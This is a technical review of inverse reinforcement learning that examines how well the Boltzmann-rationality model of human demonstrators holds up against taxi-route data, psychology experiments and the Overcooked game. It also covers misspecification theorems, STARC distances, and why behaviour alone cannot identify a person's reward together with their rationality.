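Mai and colleagues generalise the entropy by giving the choice in each state its own weight, so their model can treat the two cases differently. In one of their examples, two overlapping routes and a separate one start out equally good. As one of the overlapping routes improves, the standard model reduces the probabilities of the other two routes by the same proportion. With a weight of ½ on the choice where the overlapping routes divide, most of the reduction falls on the other overlapping route, which becomes less than half as likely as the separate route.

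### What taxi drivers did

The Pittsburgh taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues compares the two models on real route choices. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the data to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 for testing.

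Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route. The researchers measured how much of the real route's distance the prediction covered, and how often the two matched for at least 90 per cent of the distance:

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90 per cent matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
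| Optimal-value model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Optimal-value model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Soft-value model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The soft-value model was significantly better than the others on every measure. Its log probability was 1.06 higher than the optimal-value model's, so it typically assigned almost three times as much probability to a driver's actual route. Its advantage in predicting a single route was small, about 1.5 percentage points of distance.

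The two rows for the optimal-value model use the same learned costs, but one predicts the most likely route under the model and the other predicts the route with the lowest total cost. The lowest-cost route matched better by 0.44 points. Label bias would produce a difference in this direction, but its small size suggests that label bias did little harm to these predictions.

The log probabilities are harder to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the soft-value model over a fixed class of reasonably good routes, instead of all possible ones, to save time and limit the number of loops. Excluding bad routes raises the probability of every route that remains. If the optimal-value model also spread probability over the bad routes, this difference accounts for part of the gap. The restriction also reduces some of the soft-value model's problem with duplicates, since a road network contains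 many pointless variations on any sensible trip. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the log probabilities to the training trips in the paper's text, but to the withheld trips in the table's caption.

Even if we accept the figures, they support one version of the Boltzmann rule over the other more directly than they support the rule itself. None of the rival methods assumed, for example, a fixed rate of mistakes regardless of cost, so the study could not show that drivers' mistakes become exponentially rarer as their cost rises. The study also fitted one set of costs to all 25 drivers, and a model fitted this way can predict the group's routes well and still be wrong about every driver. If half of the drivers always took route 3 and the other half always took the shared road, the combined record would look like one person choosing at random at the first fork.

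Mai and colleagues' taxi data test independence from irrelevant alternatives more directly. Allowing for overlap between routes and for the number of roads at each point raised the log-likelihood of the held-out trips from −566.4 to −523.4, a gain of about 0.12 per trip. The share of trips matched for at least 90 per cent of their length rose from 63.5 to 67.1 per cent. These drivers apparently did not treat every complete route as a separate option.

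### Choosing between similar routes

Bobu and colleagues tested the duplicates problem in an online experiment with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route around it. One group chose between two mirror-image routes, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had those two routes plus two more on the right, all with the same length and number of turns.

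If the right-hand routes are equally attractive, the Boltzmann model predicts that the two additions reduce the share going left to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent went left. The group had only 37 people, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 57 per cent, and the Boltzmann prediction is just outside it.

Their alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by the number of similar ones, so that near-duplicates share their probability:

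$$p(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}.$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sum runs over all available trajectories including ξ itself, and s measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. We can set s to 1 for identical routes and 0 for completely different ones. If our driver values all three routes equally and routes 1 and 2 are practically identical, routes 1 and 2 each have a weight of ½ and route 3 has a weight of 1. The probabilities are then ¼, ¼ and ½. If routes 1 and 2 have nothing in common, all three get ⅓. If the similarity between routes 1 and 2 is ½, the probabilities are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43.

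In the experiment, LESS predicted that the share going left would stay at 47.5 per cent, which is consistent with the observed 41 per cent. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted. Participants picked a line on a screen, with no consequences, and they could see every option, so the result may not carry over to drivers who have to think of the routes themselves.

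LESS did not help in every setting. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a mug. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the learner compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In one task, the mug had to stay away from a laptop. When the learner used one person's demonstration and a sample of up to 100 trajectories, its inferences varied less from sample to sample with LESS than with the Boltzmann model. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more stable results. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the comparison measures stability, not accuracy.

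### How people interpret other people's actions

Researchers often cite psychology experiments in support of the Boltzmann rule. Brown and Niekum, for example, describe it as an effective model of human behaviour and cite Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*, among other evidence. But that paper's experiments tested how people interpret an agent's movements, not how people move.

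In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot travel through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the answers of a Bayesian learner that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent. The best version of the learner allowed for the agent changing its goal on the way, and its answers correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A simple rule that used only the direction of the latest step reached 0.96, so most of the stimuli did not require a planning model. The planning model did better where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

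In the second experiment, participants judged what the agent's goal had been at earlier points on a completed path. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.95 with the planning model and 0.91 with the simple rule. In the third, 23 participants saw an agent reach its destination from several starting points and predicted its path from a new one. If the agent kept making a detour through the same spot, they concluded that it wanted to stop there. A version of the model with such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions.

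This is good evidence that people expect others to act roughly as the Boltzmann model predicts, but that expectation could be wrong even if everyone shares it. The researchers designed the dots' movements themselves, so the results cannot show how often real people make mistakes that greatly reduce their reward.

The experiments are still informative about β. The β that best matched the participants' judgments was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a noisier agent in the second experiment partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the agents decided where to go. The best-fitting β also depended on which goals the model could represent. In the first experiment, a version that allowed the agent only one fixed goal fitted best with β = 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as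 an error. A low fitted β may therefore mean that the person is careless or that the learner's model omits something the person wants.

### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the Boltzmann model on people's actions in a setting where the reward was known. They object mainly to the model's assumption that a person's mistakes are independent of each other. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. Because the Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones, it still gives route B the highest probability on the fifth day.

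They propose that people choose a whole policy by the Boltzmann rule and then stay with it:

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,J(\pi)\big).$$

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The formula gives a prior over policies, which the observer updates after each action using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose one of two routes is worth 1 more than the other and β = 1. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives the worse route a probability of 27 per cent every morning. A model of habits might instead assume that 27 per cent of people always take the worse route and the rest never do. Both models make the same prediction for the first morning, but after seeing somebody take the worse route once, the ordinary model still predicts 27 per cent for the next day, while the habit model predicts 100 per cent. Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution also includes policies between these extremes, and they set it to favour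 fairly predictable ones.

Their human data came from Overcooked, a computer game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tested, neither the Boltzmann model nor an optimal policy predicted players' next actions better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player in less than three minutes and did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing, although it had no such recordings. Players often repeated the same inefficient action whenever they returned to the same position, but the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different action.

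This is a striking failure, since a Boltzmann model with β = 0 is a random guess. Including the players' goals in the model gave it no advantage. But the result comes from one fast game in which players have little time to think and must also adjust to a partner. The taxi study found that a Boltzmann model predicts drivers' routes fairly well, and professional drivers know their city and have strong reasons to save time.

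Some of the new model's success may also come from something other than habit. Laidlaw and Dragan simulated people who walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Their model predicted better than the ordinary one even for those who chose a side at random every time. The new model learned from their behavior that they never turned back halfway, while the ordinary model kept predicting occasional reversals.

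The researchers also trained artificial partners for the game and paired them with a simulated human player. Partners trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if the main benefit comes from adapting to each person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with a memory may simply be harder to train.

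They expect a more accurate behavioural model to improve reward inference too, but leave testing this to future work. Allowing for habits would also make repeated behaviour much weaker evidence. Suppose a driver takes the same one of two roads 20 times, and the learner has to infer whether that road is worth 1 more or 1 less to her than the other. With independent mistakes and β = 1, the 20 trips are 485 million times as likely if the road is worth 1 more than if it is worth 1 less. If she chose once by the same rule and then stuck to her choice, they are only 2.7 times as likely, however many more trips she makes.

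## How wrong is the inferred reward when the Boltzmann model is wrong?

Suppose our driver follows the soft-value model with β = 1, and route 3 is worth 0.3 more to her than routes 1 and 2. She takes route 3 on only 40 per cent of her trips, because having two routes raises the soft value of the shared road. A learner that assumes the optimal-value model infers from her more frequent choice of the shared road that she prefers it by 0.39. An agent that maximised this inferred reward would never take route 3, her favourite, and observing more trips would not correct the error.

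In other cases a wrong model does no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out which cases are which. The learner assumes a behavioural model f, while the demonstrator really follows another model, g. After unlimited observation, the learner settles on some reward that would produce the observed policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" if four conditions hold:

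1. If f applied to R₁ gives the same policy as g applied to R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are different.

In the first and most important condition, R₂ is the demonstrator's reward, R₁ is the reward the learner infers, and ε bounds the error. The second requires the learner to be accurate when its model is right. This rules out a g that passes only because it never produces the behaviour that the learner would misinterpret even with a correct model. The third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. The definition sets a worst-case standard, because a single pair of rewards can violate it.

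### The distance between two rewards

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, can overstate or understate how differently two reward functions rank policies. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway, a coast road and a back road, after which the trip ends. Rewards of (3, 1, 2) and (30, 10, 20) rank every policy in the same order despite being 33.7 apart. Rewards of (0.01, −0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01, 0) are only 0.03 apart, but they produce opposite rankings.

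Skalse and Abate use the STARC metric instead, the scale from 0 to 1 on which Skalse and Abate also compare rewards that fit the same policy:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert_2.$$

Here c(R) is the smallest reward function that differs from R only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. For the three roads, shaping can only add the same amount to each, so c subtracts the average. The reward (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0), and dividing by its length gives (0.71, −0.71, 0). The reward (30, 10, 20) maps to the same point, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. The two tiny rewards map to opposite points, so the distance between them is 1.

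If a reward makes all policies equally good, c(R) is zero and stays zero, so that reward is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that favours some policies. Our two original learners' best-fitting rewards are this far apart, since one learner finds that the driver has no preference and the other finds that she prefers route 3.

If an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high as its old one under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch would cause a large loss.

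If some policies are better than others under each of two rewards, Skalse and Abate's formula puts the rewards 0.71 apart when they are at right angles and 0.5 apart when the angle between them is 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between two nearly unrelated rewards, and say that almost all pairs are about this far apart. An error of 0.5 is therefore slightly less bad than they suggest, though still large.

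### Which errors are harmless?

If f reveals the full ranking of policies when it is correct, as both Boltzmann models do, then f is ε-robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that never moves a reward by more than ε. The demonstrator must behave just as the learner would expect if her reward differed by at most ε.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already answered two stricter questions. They asked when the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, and when it at least has the right optimal policies:

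| The learner assumes | Right ranking of all policies | Right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator | Not guaranteed even if the model is right | Only if the model is right |
| Optimal-value Boltzmann model | Only β may be wrong | If every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent |
| Soft-value Boltzmann model | Only β may be wrong | No simple rule known |

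The condition for optimal policies in the middle row is broad. It covers Brown and Niekum's demonstrator, whose mistakes were no rarer when they lost more reward, and a driver whose β varies from place to place, as in Lerner's model. But it excludes the driver at the start of this section, who takes the better road less often than the worse one. It also excludes someone who keeps to a worse road out of habit or has never heard of the best road.

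An inferred reward can yield the right optimal policy and still rank other policies wrongly. For example, a driver might be careful at a busy junction (β = 2), where a wrong turn lowers her reward by 1, and careless at a quiet one (β = ½), where a wrong turn lowers it by 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 at both junctions infers losses of 2 and 1. An agent that optimizes the inferred reward makes the right turn at both, but if roadworks force it to make one of the two mistakes, it chooses the one at the quiet junction, which is worse.

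Even a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere can lead to the wrong inferred reward if the prior fixes the reward's scale. Suppose a driver with β = ⅓ chooses between two roads, one of which is worth 1 more to her than the other. The learner assumes β = 1 and considers only reward differences of −1, 0 and +1, with equal prior probability. She takes the better road on about 58 of 100 trips. The learner's model predicts 73 if she prefers that road and 50 if she is indifferent, so after those 100 trips it assigns a 98 per cent probability to her being indifferent. Brown and Niekum also fixed the scale of the rewards, which helps explain why their bounds failed when β was 50.

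### Models that are only slightly wrong

The 2023 paper showed that a learner with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities cannot be sure of finding the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate added that if the values were nearly right, the inferred policies would presumably be similar to the correct ones. Their 2024 paper found no such guarantee:

| What is slightly wrong | Behavioural models affected | The worst-case error is at least |
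|---|---|---|
| The policy | All continuous models | Arbitrarily close to 1 |
| The discount factor | All that ignore potential shaping | 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities | All that ignore next-state redistribution | 0.5 |

These limits hold however small the mistake is. Both Boltzmann models fall under all three, and the optimality model falls under the last two.

The first result comes from weak preferences. With β = 1, a driver who prefers the motorway to the coast road by 0.02 takes it on 50.5 per cent of trips, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it on 49.5 per cent. A shift of one percentage point is enough to change which road the inferred reward favours. Any learner has to estimate the policy from a limited number of trips, so its estimate can be off by this much.

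Skalse and Abate concede that such weak preferences are unlikely, but they prove that requiring all rewards to have the same length does not help. For the two roads, the reward vectors (7.08, 7.06) and (7.06, 7.08) both have a length of about 10 but rank the roads in opposite orders, because almost all of the length comes from a constant added to both rewards, which doesn't affect any choice.

A minimum strength of preference does help. If the driver always prefers one road by at least 1, she takes it on at least 73 per cent of trips, and a shift of one percentage point cannot change which road she appears to prefer. The nearly indifferent driver, meanwhile, loses only 0.02 in reward by taking the wrong road. This is a total failure under STARC only because the metric compares the loss with the equally small gap between her best and worst policies.

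Some small departures from the Boltzmann model change the inferred rewards a lot without doing much harm. Suppose the motorway, the coast road and a road to a quarry have rewards of 0, −1 and −20. A Boltzmann-rational driver would practically never take the quarry road, but lapses of attention take her there once in a thousand trips. The learner then infers a reward of about −6.6 for that road instead of −20. The Euclidean error is 13.4, but the STARC distance is only 0.05.

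### A wrong discount factor

On the earlier map, the shared road leads to a last stretch, while route 3 goes straight to the destination and is worth 0. The driver's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.95. If the shared road is worth −91 to her and the last stretch +100, the trip by the shared road is worth −91 + 0.90 × 100 = −1, so she usually takes route 3.

From this, the learner might infer rewards of −1 for the shared road and 0 for the last stretch. But at the learner's discount factor of 0.95, the true reward makes the shared road worth −91 + 95 = +4, so the inferred reward ranks the roads in the wrong order. The ranking can also be wrong at the driver's discount factor of 0.90. Rewards of +94 for the shared road and −100 for the last stretch would explain her behaviour equally well at 0.95, since 94 − 95 = −1, but at 0.90 they make the shared road worth 94 − 90 = +4,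 when its true value is −1.

These examples need large rewards that nearly cancel. If the last stretch is worth between −10 and 10, the wrong discount factor changes the value of the shared road by at most 0.5, which matters only if the two roads are nearly equal in value. The 2023 paper notes that some restrictions remove the problem. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

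A large error in the discount factor can mislead a learner even when the rewards are ordinary. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent between stopping now at a café worth 1 and driving 20 steps to a beach. The beach must be worth 8.2 to her, but a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that it is worth only 1.2. Such errors are easy to make because, as Skalse and Abate point out, published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

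### Wrong transition probabilities

Mistakes about transition probabilities have a similar effect. The level crossing was shut on one trip in five. If the driver believes it is shut half the time and loses 10 whenever it is, she acts as though she loses 5 on average by taking the road. A learner that assumes she knows the true frequency infers that she loses 25 when the crossing is shut. The theorem also covers much smaller mistakes, since it requires the two sets of probabilities to differ for only one action in one state.

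Viano and colleagues (2021) also studied learners with the wrong transition probabilities and, according to Skalse and Abate, proposed an algorithm that reduces the effect. Skalse and Abate recommend more methods of this kind.

Their theorems do not show how often large errors occur. Skalse and Abate suggest finding out by choosing a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95 per cent probability, then checking for robustness within that set. If robustness holds and the learner picks its answers from that set, its error stays within ε with at least that probability. This method requires deciding first which rewards are likely, so the result would depend on something like a prior.

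### Discounting that changes over time

A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a woman who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with each following one step after the last. With k = 1, joining and exercising looks worthwhile at the start:

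$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1.$$

Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. A learner that assumes exponential discounting must either treat the membership as a mistake or infer that she enjoys buying memberships.

The 2025 paper shows that when the demonstrator discounts non-exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward to find the correct optimal policy, even when it assumes the right kind of discounting.

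A second gym member shows how this can happen. She gets 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits. Assume that both women expect to stick to any plan they make. Each values joining at 1 and, once she has joined, values exercising at −1, so the Boltzmann rule gives them the same policy. But at the start, the first woman would want somebody to make her exercise later, and the second would not. An agent meant to help them could not tell them apart by watching them at this gym.

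### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study a learner that chooses the reward weights θ with the highest likelihood, and ask whether a better model of the demonstrator always leads to better weights. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the policy the model predicts.

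The first result is negative. For any problem with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close as we like to the model, for every reward and in every state, but whose inferred weights have a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

They illustrate this with a demonstrator who chooses one number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 1, large numbers earn more reward, and if it is near 0, small ones do. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny window. If the window is small enough, this hardly changes her policy as a whole. But if she chooses 0.9, and 0.9 lies in that window, θ is almost certainly below 0.001, while the learner infers a value near 1.

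Hong and colleagues regard such a demonstrator as contrived, since her oddity falls exactly where the data are. Their second result excludes her by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. They call this strong log-concavity. If it holds for both the demonstrator and the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

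Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred weights, π* is the demonstrator's policy, and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for the true weights. The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. If the divergence falls to a quarter of its value, the bound on the distance between θ* and θ̃ halves.

Skalse and Abate call log-concavity "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also object to using the Euclidean distance between the weights and to assuming that only one reward fits best. The last objection is closely related to the first, because if changing the weights in some direction leaves the policy unchanged, as potential shaping does, the log-probabilities do not curve in that direction and c is zero.

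Hong and colleagues say that, roughly, the condition fails if raising a reward weight makes an action first less attractive and then more attractive. This happens on our driver's map if route 1 is worth θ, route 2 is worth −θ and route 3 is worth nothing. In the soft-value model, the driver takes the shared road with probability 0.88 when θ is −2, 0.67 when it is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2, because a strong preference for either route 1 or route 2 makes the second fork more valuable. The bound may still hold here, since the log-probability of a whole trip is concave on this map, but the theorem does not cover this case.

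Even for a single choice between two roads, c depends on how strong the driver's preferences can be. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the first road. This is 0.25 if she is indifferent, but only 0.007 if her reward for one road is 5 higher than for the other. If preferences that strong are possible, the factor 2/c is about 300.

Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R_max in size, it is at most

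$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

For four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the limit is 27. A divergence of 27 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of the demonstrator's actions by a factor of hundreds of billions, so the limit is too loose to be useful at this gap. It does imply that the divergence approaches zero as the discount factors approach each other. A similar limit applies when the transition probabilities are wrong.

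Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues fix the size of the largest reward and assume that a single reward fits best. The example of the driver with rewards of −91 and +100 depends on both assumptions being absent.

### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal. The learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily, while the learner assumed they did neither. In both cases the reward error grew with the policy divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors.

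The same pattern appeared in a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The demonstrators either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play.

They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them all. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed the near-optimal policy with the imitation program. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation program's share grew.

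This last test is weaker than it sounds, because a model that contains more and more of the true policy must eventually become accurate, whereas adding one known human bias at a time may not improve a model so smoothly. In each of these experiments, the learner also had to find only one number, so reward ambiguity, which most of the theorems by Skalse and Abate depend on, hardly arises.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested a wider range of biases. It changed one part of a simulated demonstrator's planning at a time, for example to make her short-sighted or too optimistic. The experiments used 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The score was the exact posterior's log loss on the true reward, so lower is better. With a uniform prior, a learner that ignored the demonstrations would score ln 64, or 4.16.

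Modeling a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 raised the log loss so much that ignoring the demonstrations could be better. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to her.

The same biases could be helpful if the learner modelled them correctly. After 30 observed actions, every type of bias except one, an exaggerated sensitivity to losses, revealed the reward better than perfectly rational behaviour did, at the most informative strength for that type. In a driving simulator, the researchers varied how far ahead the driver planned and gave the learner the correct value:

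| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity to the true reward | Return, relative to the true reward's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The first column of results comes from Bayesian inference, and the other two from a method that estimates a single reward. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake only if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed how much they cared about it. The most far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever her preference. Guessing uniformly among the four possible rewards would have given a log loss of 1.386, and inferring the reward from her behaviour was almost no better.

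In the last row, a reward with a similarity of 0.35 still led to 86 per cent of the achievable return. An inferred reward can therefore be far from the true one and still cause little loss of return in the environment where it was inferred. The theorems based on STARC concern the worst policy that somebody could choose using such a reward, which may be much worse than the one an agent actually chooses.

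Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model was often good enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even a learner with the wrong theory of short-sightedness did better, for example when it assumed heavy discounting but the demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can directly observe what a real person wants, which leaves nothing to compare the inferred reward with. Hong and colleagues made the comparison possible with human players by giving them a task whose reward the researchers had chosen. Neither study measures how wrong a learner would be about preferences people already have.

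### Options she did not know about

A model can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator is choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that they can be catastrophic.

A small example shows how the sign of an inferred preference can flip. Suppose a driver knows two roads to work, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and each extra minute lowers her reward by 0.2. With β = 1, she takes the faster road on 73 per cent of trips, so her average trip takes 41.3 minutes. The learner's map also shows a 30-minute short cut that she has never heard of.

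If the learner's only feature is minutes, it fits the weight that reproduces the driver's average time. A driver who didn't care about time would choose evenly among the three roads and average 38.3 minutes. Since this driver's average is longer, the fitted weight is +0.09 per minute, which implies that she likes driving. An agent that acted on this reward would take the 45-minute road every day.

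The Boltzmann rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so leaving out an option that the demonstrator knows about can be harmless. A learner whose model omits a third road can discard the trips on which she took it and still compare the other two correctly.

### Confidence in the wrong reward

The posterior of a Bayesian learner with the same map does not become less certain as the mistake continues. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the driver dislikes each extra minute by 0.2, which is true, or that she likes it by 0.1. On ten trips, she takes the 40-minute road seven times and the 45-minute road three times. In the learner's model, these trips are nearly four million times as likely if she likes extra minutes, because a driver who disliked them would probably have taken the short cut at least once.

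This happens because Bayes' theorem compares rewards only with one another. Each trip multiplies the odds between two rewards by the ratio of the probabilities they give to what the driver did. Over n separate trips, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows in proportion to n:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(R_1\mid\mathcal D)}{P(R_2\mid\mathcal D)}\;\to\;K(R_2)-K(R_1).$$

K(R) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the policy that the learner's model predicts for R. If the model is right, K is zero for the true reward and no other reward has a smaller K, but if the model is wrong, a false reward may have the smallest K. Here K is 1.86 for the true reward and 0.39 for the false one, so each trip multiplies the odds in favour of the false one by about 4.3 on average.

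The width of the posterior therefore depends on how much data the learner has and how sharply the model separates the rewards, but not on whether the model is true. Small errors in the model can also have large effects. Hong and colleagues cite a result by Owhadi and colleagues (2015) that two similar models can lead a Bayesian to opposite conclusions. They also cite Sprungk (2020), who finds Bayesian inference stable under a different measure of similarity between models.

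Such an error can't be detected from the posterior, but it may be detected by comparing the model's predictions with the driver's behaviour. With a weight of +0.09, the model predicts that she will use the short cut on 13 per cent of trips. If the model were right, the chance that she never used it in 50 trips would be less than one in a thousand.

This check works only because the learner has a single feature. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. If the learner could give each road its own reward, it would infer that she strongly dislikes the short cut, and its predictions would match her trips almost perfectly.

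## Can the demonstrator's rationality be inferred together with the reward?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine both the demonstrator's reward and the behavioural model. Learning the model from behaviour too would otherwise be the obvious remedy when the wrong model leads to the wrong reward.

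The demonstrator can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of her skill and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is. Even a learner that knows the whole policy therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

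Armstrong and Mindermann consider policies without randomness, but the same problem arises for a driver who takes the motorway on 80 per cent of trips and the coast road on the rest. At least three pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for the motorway, compared with the coast road | What a helpful agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: Boltzmann rule with β = 1 | +1.39 | Take the motorway |
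| Anti-rational: Boltzmann rule with β = −1 | −1.39 | Take the coast road |
| Indifferent: 80 per cent motorway, whatever the reward | 0 | Take either |

If each pair has a prior probability of ⅓, each still has a probability of ⅓ after a million trips.

Watching her on other maps does not help either, although it removes much of the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied. In the soft-value model, a driver with β and R behaves exactly like a driver with −β and −R on every map. To see why, suppose we reverse the sign of β and of every reward. At the last step every Q changes sign, so βQ and the choice probabilities stay the same. The state's soft value, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), also changes sign. This reverses the sign of every Q one step earlier, and the same argument applies at each step back to the start.

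Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. If each road can be worth anything from −1 to 1, choosing the wrong one can lose 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no other policy has a better worst case.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

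When many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then compare some absurd pairs with the intended pair, which matches our judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong.

No planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because a program for the pair needs only one extra instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy. But a few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into a program for an absurd pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action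 with the highest immediate reward. A third uses the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three have programs within a few instructions of the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour.

The intended pair of planner and reward probably isn't among the simplest, because it also has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is complex but do not prove it, and they call the claim a conjecture.

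The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the intended pair fits, so does the pair with both signs reversed, and the two programs differ in length by only a few instructions. So even if the intended pair were very simple, simplicity would hardly distinguish what the person wants from its opposite.

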